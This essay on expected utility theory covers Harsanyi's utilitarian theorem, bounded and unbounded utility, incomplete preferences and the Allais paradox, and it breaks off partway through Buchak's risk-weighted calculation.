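Economists had once treated social welfare as a sum of people's utilities, but, as Harsanyi acknowledged, that idea had not survived the criticism of Pareto's followers. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, recovered a sum from premises that do not mention adding. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states them for a fixed group of people and for lotteries over a finite set of outcomes:

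- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are *overall* satisfies the VNM axioms.
- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are *for that person* satisfies the VNM axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that we can represent the overall ranking by a sum of the individuals' VNM utilities, if we choose the scales of those utilities suitably. On scales chosen in advance, it is a weighted sum,

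G = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

in which every weight is positive. (Harsanyi wrote of social and individual *preferences*. Greaves writes of what is better, because utilitarianism is a theory about that.)

A case with two people shows where the addition comes from. Suppose each person ends up with a utility of either 1 or 0, and compare two gambles:

- An even chance that both get 1 or both get 0.
- An even chance that only the first person gets 1 or only the second does.

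Each person has an even chance of 1 or 0 in both gambles, so the gambles are equally good for each of them. By the third premise, they are equally good overall. Since overall utility averages like any other VNM utility,

G(1, 1) + G(0, 0) = G(1, 0) + G(0, 1).

Fishburn used the same condition, applied to days instead of people, to split a lifetime's utility into days. By the same algebra, G is a sum of terms, one for each person. Each term must also be linear in that person's utility, because a sure utility of ½ is as good for the person as an even chance of 1 or 0, and so must be as good overall. The weights on these utilities are positive because making one person better off and nobody worse off is an improvement.

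When applied to days, this condition was a matter of taste that people often violate. Here it follows from a principle that sounds hard to deny, though someone who cares about equality can reject it because the first gamble always treats the two people alike and the second always leaves one ahead. Greaves mentions this objection, along with doubts about whether overall goodness has to satisfy the VNM axioms, and sets both aside to focus on what the sum means.

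Harsanyi's second argument involves an observer who has to rank societies while believing that they have an equal chance of being any member. Harsanyi argued that if the observer satisfies the VNM axioms, they will rank societies by the sum of the members' VNM utilities, and that this impartial ranking is the moral one. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar device but thought the chooser would look only at the worst position in each society.

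### A weighted sum of what?

Utilitarianism holds that one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater total of *well-being*, so Harsanyi's sum of VNM utilities is utilitarian only if VNM utility measures well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he had given no reason to think it does.

Suppose each person's well-being has a definite amount and each is cautious about it, so that their VNM utility is the square root of their well-being. Suppose also that each person's utility gets equal weight. Two policies would then score as follows.

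| | Well-being | Sum | VNM utilities | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 9 and 1 | 10 | 3 and 1 | 4 |
| Policy 2 | 5 and 4 | 9 | 2.24 and 2 | 4.24 |

A utilitarian would choose policy 1, but Harsanyi's sum is higher for policy 2. His premises are consistent with this case, so they do not establish that we should maximize total well-being. They fit equally well with *prioritarianism*, the view that benefits count for more when they go to people who are worse off.

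Sen concluded that the more informative of Harsanyi's two results is "primarily a representation theorem" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015). Meacham and Weisberg similarly objected that a single agent who can be represented as a maximizer is not necessarily one. Weymark's *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) traces Sen's criticism to the claim that VNM theory is ordinal, while Harsanyi's utilitarian conclusions need cardinal utility. For example, we could represent the contractor's preferences by averaging u, or by w with logarithms. If we describe everyone by w, the overall ranking no longer follows the sum of their numbers, although nobody's preferences have changed.

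Weymark, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), describes Harsanyi's results as supporting "weighted utilitarian" rules. If we double Ann's utilities and halve her weight, the overall ranking stays the same, so we can always choose units that make every weight 1. But we would then be deriving the units from that ranking, which already includes a judgment about how much Ann's good counts against Ben's, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that judgment is fair to Ann.

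According to Fleurbaey and Mongin, economists who disliked utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's criticism without examining it further, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it. Mongin (1994) tried to answer part of it by extending Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem concerns one fixed set of individual preferences, so by itself it does not require the weights to stay the same if people's preferences change. Mongin proved a version for rules that must cover many possible sets of individual utilities. He argued that this version answers at least one of Sen's main objections, though he thought several questions of interpretation remained.

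Sen and Weymark's objection assumes that "well-being" already referred to a quantity with its own scale, which VNM utility might not match. Greaves answers more directly that the word probably did not refer to such a quantity. Utilitarians before the 1940s could say that one life was better for a person than another, but their use of the word did not settle how to compare the sizes of two improvements. Several scales, including VNM utility, fitted what they said. If so, there was no single precise doctrine that Harsanyi failed to capture. He chose one way of making utilitarianism precise and argued that this version is true.

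For the two policies, this means asking why 9 and 1, rather than 3 and 1, are the right measure of well-being. If Harsanyi's premises hold and the weights are equal, policy 2 is better overall on either description. Sen and Weymark can dispute only whether the reason for choosing it should be called "utilitarian", which Greaves calls a semantic storm in a teacup.

This seems right about the history of the word, but the objection still limits how people can use the theorem. Some people now have a definite scale in mind, such as counts of just noticeable increments or people's own judgments of which improvements are larger. A health service that asks patients to rate their happiness from 0 to 10 and then maximizes the total cannot cite Harsanyi in support unless it first shows that a risky prospect is as good for a patient as its average rating, so that a certain 5 is exactly as good as an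 even chance of 0 or 10.

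## Whether one utility function can cover every decision

Fishburn's contractor had utilities for four results of one building job. A function that covered every decision he could face would also have to assign utilities to outcomes for his health, his marriage and his grandchildren's prospects, all on the same scale as a $50,000 profit. The VNM theorem applies to any set of outcomes if the agent's preferences over lotteries on that set satisfy the axioms. But someone who readily accepts the axioms for one job may hesitate to accept them for all outcomes at once.

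### Small worlds and the grand world

An outcome is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. "Win $100" does not, because the winner still faces all the uncertainty of the rest of their life. Savage discussed this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A man choosing between a sedan and a convertible knows he will get the car he picks, but how much he will enjoy the convertible depends on facts he doesn't yet know, such as where he will spend his holidays. In Savage's terms, the outcomes in a simplified description like this one, a *small world*, are gambles in the complete description, the *grand world*.

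Suppose a woman has a 90% chance of keeping her job this year. The table gives her utilities for the lives that might follow a raffle.

| | Keeps her job (90%) | Loses her job (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins $100 | 60 | 20 | 56 |
| Wins nothing | 59 | 14 | 54.5 |

The $100 adds 1 unit of utility if she keeps her job and 6 if she loses it, for an average of 1.5. An analyst who knows nothing about her job can measure this average from her choices between raffle tickets. An even chance of $100 has a utility of 55.25 whether or not we include the job in the calculation, as long as the raffle's outcome is independent of whether she keeps it.

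A ticket that pays $100 if she loses her job raises her expected utility by 0.1 × 6, or 0.6, as much as a 40% chance of $100 in the raffle. A ticket that pays $100 if she keeps her job raises it by 0.9, as much as a 60% chance in the raffle. Since 40% and 60% sum to one, her answers look consistent, and the analyst will conclude that she thinks she has a 40% chance of losing her job, when she actually thinks it is 10%. Savage recognised this danger and used the name *pseudo-microcosm* for a small world in which a person's preferences satisfy his axioms but imply different probabilities from those of the grand world.

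Preferences that satisfy the axioms in the grand world can also break them in a small one. Suppose a man likes a trip to Norway and a trip to Egypt equally, but has to buy clothes before he leaves. Either trip has a utility of 10 with the right clothes and 4 with the wrong ones. If the travel company tosses a coin at the airport to decide where he goes, he has an even chance of having the wrong clothes, and his expected utility is 7. He therefore prefers either trip, known in advance, to the coin toss, which violates independence. The violation disappears if we include his clothes in the outcomes, as in "Norway with a warm coat", but then we have to include his shopping in the problem.

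The economist Ken Binmore argues in *Rational Decisions* (2009) that we should use Savage's theory only in small worlds. He builds on Savage's contrast between two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". Following the first to its extreme would mean choosing a plan now for our entire lives, with a response to everything that could happen. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought that people could not plan even a picnic that way.

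Binmore thinks consistency is worth having only if we have been able to consider every possibility before deciding. In a small world, a person can do this, find the judgments that conflict, and revise them until they fit together. In a large world, new evidence may show that their list of possibilities was wrong. A scientist who gets a result that none of their theories allowed should rethink the problem, and has no reason to stay consistent with opinions they formed before they understood it.

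Binmore mainly objects to the idea that we can have rational probabilities for everything. The VNM theorem takes probabilities as given, so it avoids that part of his objection. But a similar point applies to preferences. The contractor can compare four amounts of profit and check his answers against one another, but he has had no chance to do this for outcomes he has never imagined.

Defenders of a single function reply that small problems approximate the large one, just as an engineer designing a bridge ignores Jupiter's gravity even though it acts on the bridge. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) adds that Savage required only that an ideal agent *could* compare any two conceivable acts, and that we can add hypothetical options to a problem without changing the agent's preferences between the original ones.

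This reply explains why small-world utilities work if there is a grand-world function for them to approximate, but it doesn't establish that there is one. The raffle and the trips also suggest that we often don't need one. To trust the woman's raffle utilities, we need to know that the raffle is independent of the rest of her life and that she doesn't have to prepare for the result. We can check both without ranking all the lives she could lead.

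### Green socks and immortality

Continuity, the axiom that rules out infinite differences in importance, is easy to accept for a contractor's profits, but *VNM expected utility theory* applies it to someone who prefers green socks to red ones and would also love to be immortal. Continuity implies that some chance of immortality is so small that this person would give it up to have green socks instead of red. Academian doesn't think a person has to accept this trade to be rational.

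The axiom allows the chance to be as small as we like. If going from red socks to green adds 1 unit of utility and going from red socks to immortality adds a billion billion, the person need only give up chances of less than one in a billion billion. For someone who would refuse even that, the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out a theory at the RAND Corporation in 1952. He dropped continuity, kept the other axioms, and proved that such an agent maximizes a *list* of expected utilities in order of priority. With two entries, the agent prefers L to M if

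E[u₁] is higher for L, or E[u₁] is equal for both and E[u₂] is higher for L.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She always takes the option with the greater chance of the aquarium, and considers the park only if those chances are equal. She therefore prefers a 1% chance of the aquarium, and otherwise staying at home, to a certain trip to the park. No single utility function can represent her preferences. If home is 0 and the park is 1, the aquarium must be worth more than 100, because she prefers a 1/100 chance of it to the park. The same reasoning with smaller chances shows that it must be worth more than any number. Pairs of numbers can represent her preferences, with (0, 0) for home, (0, 1) for the park and (1, 0) for the aquarium.

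Russell and Isaacs see nothing irrational in Maggie's preferences, and think theorists adopt continuity mainly because it simplifies the mathematics. But giving up continuity has two drawbacks, one of which concerns measurement. The first entry in Hausner's list is as unique as a VNM utility, but we can add any multiple of the first entry to the second without changing any preference, because the second matters only when the first is tied. Differences in the second entry are therefore comparable only between prospects that have the same first entry.

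The other drawback is that the second entry almost never affects what the agent does. If the green socks are in a drawer across the room, fetching them takes a few seconds, which slightly raises or lowers the person's chances of living forever. Someone who ranks immortality infinitely higher must choose socks on that basis alone. Academian accepts this and says such an agent should normally "keep thinking" until they find a difference in their chances of immortality. The most plausible exception Academian can find is a person with a deadline, bidding for socks in two eBay auctions that close at the same moment.

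Academian proposes keeping the VNM axioms but reading "preference" relative to a *context*, the range of outcomes under consideration. A preference then counts as a VNM preference only if the strongest preferences in that context are at most finitely many times stronger. In a context that contains only socks and ice cream, green socks have a higher utility than red. If we add immortality and human extinction, both colours get the same utility. The person may still care about the colour, but they won't give up any chance of the important outcomes for it. In effect, we keep only the first entry of Hausner's list.

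The proposal keeps the theorem but gives up on one function for every decision. The function for the widest context would be useless for buying socks, while a separate one for socks would have to leave out immortality. Someone also has to choose the context before calculating anything. A person who uses the narrow function to decide whether to cross a busy road for green socks will cross it, even though the risk makes crossing the worse option under their own wider function. If they would still cross after thinking about the traffic, their preferences satisfy continuity after all, and a single function with very unequal numbers describes them better.

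### Utility without an upper limit

Any finite list of outcomes has a best member, so the contractor's utilities for one job have an upper limit. A utility function that covers every decision may be *unbounded*, meaning it has no upper limit. Someone who thinks that for any happy life there is a longer one twice as good has such a function. It can satisfy all four axioms for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, but following it leads to some very strange choices.

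In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma*, someone has an 80% chance of living for a number of years written as 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and will otherwise die within the hour. For a penny, a powerful being offers to lengthen that life from N years to 10ᴺ, while reducing the chance of survival by one part in a million, to 79.99992%. The being then keeps repeating the offer, free of charge. Each trade looks good, but after about 2.3 billion of them, the person has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of an unimaginably long life, and gladly pays a second penny to return to the original 80% chance.

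This person's preferences go in a circle, so they break transitivity. An agent who satisfies the axioms must either prefer the final gamble to the first or refuse some trade along the way. With a utility of 0 for dying within the hour, accepting a trade means that the longer life has a utility at least one part in a million higher. If that is always true, utility grows without limit. But suppose no life can have a utility above 1, and the first lifespan already has a utility of 0.9. All the trades the person accepts can then raise the utility of survival by a factor of at most 1/0.9. They must refuse by about the 105,000th trade, while they still have at least a 72% chance of survival. (The offer to double a player's utility had no such stopping point, because it stipulated how good each prize was.)

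Yudkowsky credits the argument to Wei Dai, who pointed out that someone whose utility for lifespan is unbounded would be willing to trade an 80% chance of a long life for a tiny chance of a longer one. Breaking this trade into small steps makes it harder to reject, and Yudkowsky admits that the dilemma confuses him. Giving immortality priority over every finite life, as in Hausner's theory, doesn't help, because all the lives in these trades are finite.

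Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem extends beyond expected utility. In their version, a devil multiplies a dying person's remaining years by ten at each trade and reduces the probability by 0.1%. Any theory of how good such prospects are must have at least one of three features:

- It is *reckless*: for any sure payoff, however good, some finite payoff is so large that even an arbitrarily small chance of it is better.
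- It is *timid*: sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a tiny decrease in its probability.
- It is not transitive.

Under expected utility theory, an agent is reckless if their utility for the payoff has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Beckstead and Thomas point out that agents must also be either reckless or timid under risk-weighted expected utility, a rival theory that gives extra weight to bad results. Even with that extra weight, an agent whose utility has no upper limit is reckless.

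#### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

When a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes, reckless preferences become inconsistent. Gabriel Cramer described a coin game in 1728 that is now known as the St Petersburg gamble. In Russell and Isaacs's version, the prize starts at $2 and doubles each time the coin fails to land heads. Lin, their example player, values every extra dollar equally. If the game stopped after n tosses, it would be worth $n to her, so the full game is worth more than any finite sum. But the game always pays a finite sum, so it must be worth less to her than anything that is better than every finite sum. No possible prize is therefore worth exactly as much as the game, and no utility number, finite or infinite, can represent it. Bernoulli's logarithm avoids the problem for these payoffs but not for faster-growing ones, such as an nth payoff of 2 to the power 2ⁿ,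 whose logarithm doubles each time.

Lin's preferences can also cost her money. She has a St Petersburg ticket, and a stranger offers to swap it for another one, based on a different coin, plus $100. She pays $50 for a taxi to the stranger's house. When she arrives, she sees that the stranger's ticket has turned out to be worth $16. She doesn't know the result of her own ticket, which is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses $116 for it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the stranger's result, so she could have foreseen this and saved the $50 by staying at home.

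Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* reaches a contradiction without assuming that the agent has a utility function. Take a baseline x₀ and a series of outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each more than twice as good as the one before, meaning that the agent would rather have an even chance of x₂ or x₀ than get x₁ for certain, an even chance of x₃ or x₀ than get x₂ for certain, and so on. Consider a lottery with a 1/2 chance of x₀, a 1/4 chance of x₁, a 1/8 chance of x₂, and so on. We can describe it in two ways.

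| Chance | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | x₀ | even chance of x₀ or x₁ |
| 1/4 | x₁ | even chance of x₀ or x₂ |
| 1/8 | x₂ | even chance of x₀ or x₃ |
| … | … | … |

The agent prefers the second description in every row. But both descriptions give each outcome the same overall chance, so they describe the same lottery. The second, for example, gives x₁ half of a 1/2 chance, which is 1/4. If an agent who prefers the second description in every row must also prefer it overall, this agent prefers the lottery to itself.

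Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to give up unbounded utility, but concedes that people may not be able to choose what they care about. Someone who keeps unbounded utility could instead deny that preferring every row means preferring the whole. Russell and Isaacs consider this a serious drawback, because that principle extends independence from finite to infinite mixtures, and they think the best arguments for the finite principle support the infinite one equally well. Lin's wasted taxi fare illustrates one of these arguments. An agent who violates the finite principle can also follow their preferences at every stage and end up with less than they could have had for certain.

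Several of Christiano's readers suggested restricting the lotteries, for example to those with finitely many outcomes or finite expected utility. Similarly, *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utilities along with the better-behaved infinite gambles. Fishburn had proved that the original axioms force utility to be bounded. These approaches work mathematically, but Christiano replies that our real uncertainty about the world may already resemble a St Petersburg gamble if we care about the number of happy people and can't rule out ever larger universes. In that case, a function meant to cover every decision would fail on the ones we actually face.

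Giving up continuity doesn't rescue unbounded utility either. According to Russell and Isaacs, a rational agent's preferences can't contain an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last relative to some fixed baseline. Maggie satisfies this condition, although the aquarium is infinitely better for her than the park. Someone who considered each outing in an endless series infinitely better than the last would violate it, as Lin does.

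#### The cost of a limit

A bounded function avoids these contradictions, but it can make the value of what we do here depend on events we can't affect. When utility is already close to its limit, even an enormous improvement adds very little. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with lives in a distant galaxy, and their case is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a planner's utility for x billion good lives is x/(x + 1), which never reaches 1. There is an even chance that a distant galaxy contains 1,000 billion such lives, and otherwise there are none anywhere. The planner can carry out one of two projects:

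- If the distant galaxy is inhabited, the project creates as many good lives here as we like to imagine.
- If the distant galaxy is empty, the project has one chance in 500 of creating 1,000 billion good lives here.

The first project can raise expected utility by at most ½ × 1/1,001, or about 0.0005. The second raises it by ½ × 1/500 × 1,000/1,001, or about 0.001. The planner therefore chooses the second, even though it is 500 times less likely to create anyone, it may create far fewer lives, and the distant galaxy does not make the new lives here any worse.

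This drawback is serious for someone who thinks each good life matters equally, wherever it is and however many others there are, but less so for the contractor, who may well think there is a limit to how good his own life could be. Russell and Isaacs warn against relying too much on intuition here, because people are bad at judging large numbers. In one experiment, a group asked about saving 20,000 birds was willing to pay no more than a group asked about saving 2,000.

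### Decisions that come only once

People often defend averaging by appealing to the long run. Suppose the contractor could take 100 separate jobs, each with a 60% chance of a $50,000 profit and a 40% chance of a $10,000 loss. His expected total profit would be $2.6 million, and his chance of making less than $1 million would be below one in a million. So he would almost certainly do better with these jobs than with 100 guaranteed profits of $10,000.

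This argument has little bearing on a single job. The contractor prefers a certain profit of $10,000 to one such gamble, and he can do so knowing that he will never bid again. The axioms and the proof don't involve repetition, and even von Neumann and Morgenstern's reading of probabilities as frequencies doesn't require anyone to play more than once. He might refuse one job and accept a hundred without being inconsistent, since his utilities for the results of one job don't determine how he ranks totals of up to $5 million.

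Joe Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2* considers a different worry, using a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Anyone who takes the gamble once can predict that they will save nobody. Carlsmith thinks we should still take it because saving 1,000 people is so important, and he gives three arguments to make that importance vivid.

One of them treats the small chance as a series of larger ones. Suppose someone is always indifferent between saving some number of people and an even chance of saving twice as many or nobody. Then they are indifferent between saving one person and tossing a coin for two. If the coin lands heads, they are indifferent between keeping those two and tossing again for four. After seven tosses, they have a 1/128 chance, or about 0.8%, of saving 128 people, which is as good to them as saving one for certain. A 1% chance of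 saving 1,000 is even better to them.

Another argument uses an urn with 100 numbered balls, where drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people, including Bob. Saving Bob if ball 2 is drawn instead would be no better or worse, since the two balls are equally likely. If we reassign the others in the same way until every ball saves ten people, the gamble is certain to save ten, which is better than saving one.

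Carlsmith also asks what the people in danger would want. If 1,000 people are drowning and the sure option saves one at random, each has a 0.1% chance of living. The gamble gives each a 1% chance, so they would all prefer it.

These arguments use more than the VNM axioms. Suppose a rescuer's utility is the square root of the number of people saved. Saving one person then scores 1, and a 1% chance of saving 1,000 scores 0.01 × 31.6, or about 0.32. This rescuer takes the sure option and satisfies every axiom. A coin toss that saves either two people or no one scores only 0.71, so the rescuer would refuse the first toss. Moving Bob to another ball would be an improvement, because it makes a complete failure less likely. Only the argument from the drowning people gives this rescuer a reason to reconsider, and it relies on those people's interests, as Harsanyi's theorem does.

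Carlsmith says that lives are an unusually easy case, because we can count them and their values plausibly don't depend on one another. He adds that expected utility theory requires consistency but does not determine what is worth risking. The prospect of predictably losing may therefore be an objection to a particular utility function, but not to the axioms, which allow people to avoid long shots. Carlsmith also notes that repeating the coin tosses without limit leads an agent with unbounded utility to accept a long shot, however unlikely, if the prize is big enough. This is one reason he is interested in bounded functions.

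One reader thought the sure rescue was also attractive because, in a real emergency, we would doubt that the chance of saving 1,000 people was really 1%, while a nearly certain rescue would need to rest on clear evidence. This doubt is about whether the small-world description is right, and it can justify the sure option even for someone who values every life equally.

### Utilities for events

Savage's grand world requires complete outcomes, and no human being could describe even one. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided them in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), with axioms that the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed. In their theory, an agent assigns both a probability P and a utility V to *events*, such as "I win $100" or "it rains tomorrow". If events A and B can't both happen, and at least one of them is possible, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities, weighted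 by how likely they are:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the woman in the earlier example has a 10% chance of winning $100. She has a 9% chance of winning and keeping her job, with a utility of 60, and a 1% chance of winning and losing her job, with a utility of 20. The formula gives "I win $100" a utility of (0.09 × 60 + 0.01 × 20)/0.10, which is 56, as before. We could divide "I win and keep my job" further, according to her health or the weather, and never have to stop. Bolker's axioms assume that every possible event divides in this way, so the theory doesn't need complete outcomes.

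Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that utility is better understood as something an agent assigns directly to events. In his view, the agent need not have a computable function that takes a complete description of the world and returns a number. In one of his examples, an agent cares only about whether somebody ever presses a certain button, at any time in an endless future. A program calculating the utility of a whole history could examine only finitely many days before answering. If nobody had pressed the button by then, it could not determine whether somebody would press it later. But the agent can still give the event "somebody presses the button eventually" a high utility and revise its probability as the days pass.

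Jeffrey's theory also allows agents to care about the random process that produces an outcome. Academian describes a parent who would rather toss a coin to decide which of her children gets a car than simply give it to one of them. The VNM theorem assumes that the randomizing device doesn't matter to her. In Jeffrey's theory, "my daughter gets the car after a coin toss" is an event with its own utility.

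In exchange, a person's preferences determine the numbers less exactly. Suppose a person gives a fine weekend and a wet weekend a probability of 1/2 each, with utilities of 1 and −1. "The weekend is fine or wet" then has a utility of 0. It also has a utility of 0 if we give the fine weekend a probability of 3/4 and a utility of 2/3, and the wet one a probability of 1/4 and a utility of −2. If we adjust the numbers for every other event by the same rule, the person's ranking of events stays the same. But the utility of "fine or wet" moves from halfway between those of the wet and fine weekends to three-quarters of the way up. Ratios between differences in utility, which have a definite meaning for a VNM agent, therefore depend here on an arbitrary choice.

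Jeffrey's theory recovers the ordinary interval scale if the agent's utilities are unbounded both above and below. It can therefore measure most precisely the preferences that cause the most trouble in a St Petersburg gamble.

A person can thus have a utility function that covers every event they consider without describing a complete world. Bolker's axioms still require them to rank any two of those events, even if the two have little in common.

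## Whether rationality requires a utility function

By the VNM theorem, anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms has a utility function, but the theorem does not show that anyone must satisfy them. An argument that a rational person must have a utility function therefore needs a separate defence of each axiom. Critics most often dispute completeness, which requires a ranking of any two lotteries, and independence, which requires that ranking to stay the same when both are mixed with a third lottery in the same proportion.

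### Options that a person cannot rank

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) describes someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. She might find them equally good. If so, she should prefer the egg with a dollar added to the album, because she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. If she still has no preference, she is not indifferent between the egg and the album but has a *preferential gap* between them, which violates completeness. She may still have to take one of them, but she can pick arbitrarily without ranking them.

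The check assumes that her preferences are transitive. If they aren't, she could find the album exactly as good as the egg alone and as the egg with the dollar, just as Fishburn's person found a coin toss as good as $35 and as good as $36. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact conditions under which answers like hers reveal incompleteness. It concludes that such answers need not be a problem for rational choice, and arguably are one only if her preferences are complete. She would have to break transitivity to give these answers if her preferences were complete, but if they are incomplete she need not break any other axiom.

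Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends completeness against the complaint that nobody could have an opinion about every pair of options. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. A calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum, and a person could likewise be disposed to rank any two options without having considered them all. But the woman has already compared the egg with the album and still has no ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a weightier example, the life of an ascetic monk and the life of a happy libertine. The question of which life contains more good may have no good answer, yet giving each a utility forces us to compare them.

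Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, and hard to accept even as a standard for rational people. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), he showed that if an agent satisfies suitable versions of the other axioms over finitely many outcomes, there is a function u whose average is higher for lottery L than for lottery M whenever the agent prefers L to M. An agent who maximizes this function never takes a lottery while a preferred one is available. But L may also have the higher average when the agent has no preference between the two, so we can't recover the agent's preferences from u.

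To recover them, we need several functions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that if an agent satisfies the standard axioms apart from completeness, there is a *set* of VNM utility functions such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x) for every u in the set.

The theorem covers any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones. Two functions are enough for the egg and the album.

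| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Album | 8 | 9 |
| Egg | 10 | 6 |
| Egg and a dollar | 10.1 | 6.1 |

Both functions rank the egg with the dollar above the egg alone, so she prefers the egg with the dollar. They rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, and the dollar is too small to change either ranking. She can still rank many gambles. For example, an 80% chance of the album scores 6.4 on the first function and 7.2 on the second, while a 60% chance of the egg scores 6 and 3.6, so she prefers the chance of the album.

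Dubra and colleagues also show that the set of utility functions is unique in a well-defined sense. Each function's zero and unit are arbitrary, and adding any average of u and v to the set changes no preference, because the average agrees with u and v wherever they agree with each other. Whether one difference in utility is larger than another had a definite answer for Fishburn's contractor, but it can now depend on which function in the set is used. *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) uses a different representation, which gives each lottery an interval of utilities instead of a number.

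Giving up completeness also makes the theory harder to test. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* shows that checking whether someone's choices fit an incomplete preference can be computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations. Without completeness, some apparent mistakes may also not be mistakes. Researchers usually call it irrational to choose differently when the same options are described differently, but Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, point out that this standard assumes complete preferences. If the woman's preferences don't rank her options, a description that reminds her of her wedding could lead her to pick the album without contradicting any preference she holds.

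### The Allais choices

Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, which later experimenters usually replaced with $1 million and $5 million. A person chooses between A and B, then between C and D.

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
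| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because they don't want to risk a certain fortune. They then choose D, because an 11% chance and a 10% chance seem much the same and D has the larger prize. No utility function fits both choices. Preferring A to B means that

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0),

where the numbers in brackets are millions of dollars. Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

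0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1),

which contradicts the first result. We made no assumption about how the person values money, so no amount of curvature in the utility function would help.

Savage at first gave the same answers as Allais's typical respondent. He then imagined a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with one ticket for the first column of the table, ten for the second and 89 for the third. If one of the 89 comes up, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. If one of the other eleven comes up, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. Savage decided that his choice should depend only on those eleven tickets, kept his preference for A, and changed his second answer to C.

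Since the late 1970s, decision theorists have mostly used the choices in the Allais paradox as evidence that people do not maximize expected utility. Mongin (2017) reconstructs a *normative* argument that was scattered through Allais's writings. Allais thought that sensible people could make these choices and that the theory was therefore wrong about rationality. No survey can settle whether he was right, but it matters how often people make these choices and whether they still make them when they see the problem clearly.

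Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected data from 81 experiments in 29 studies, with 8,947 observations. They compared how common Allais's pattern, A and D, was with how common the opposite violation, B and C, was. According to a companion paper, *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022), Allais's pattern was significantly more common in 38 of the experiments (47%), the opposite pattern was significantly more common in 16 (20%), and there was no significant difference in the other 27 (33%).

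The patterns depend heavily on the experiment's design. In an earlier draft that covered 83 experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues list the share of participants who gave each pair of answers. A majority gave Allais's pair in only seven experiments, all with hypothetical money. Huck and Müller gave the choices to samples representative of the Dutch population. When the prizes were millions of hypothetical dollars, 34% gave Allais's answers and 16% gave the opposite ones. When the top prize was about $28 in real money, 19% gave Allais's answers and 7% the opposite ones. Among students who played for the same small real prizes in a laboratory, 92% gave answers consistent with expected utility.

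Conlisk's experiments are the most relevant to Savage's argument. In the basic version, 44% of participants gave Allais's answers. When Conlisk presented the choices in three steps, as compound lotteries, the figure fell to 11%, though another 17% now made the opposite violation. Much of the appeal of Allais's pattern seems to depend on how people see the problem. This supports Savage's view that the pattern is a mistake, but it isn't conclusive. A critic could say that the stepwise version draws attention away from the certainty of A, which Allais thought a sensible person could value.

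The companion paper found a second violation more often. In a typical example, people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so independence implies that the preference should not change. This pattern appeared in 85 of 143 designs (59%), and its reverse in 15 (10%).

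### Caring about risk and fairness

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends people who give Allais's answers. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she gives each person a *risk function* r as well as utilities and probabilities. To value a gamble, we start with the utility of its worst outcome. We then add each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. For outcomes x₁, x₂ and x₃, from worst to best, the value is

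u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that may not happen. Suppose the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. The four Allais lotteries then have these values:

- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
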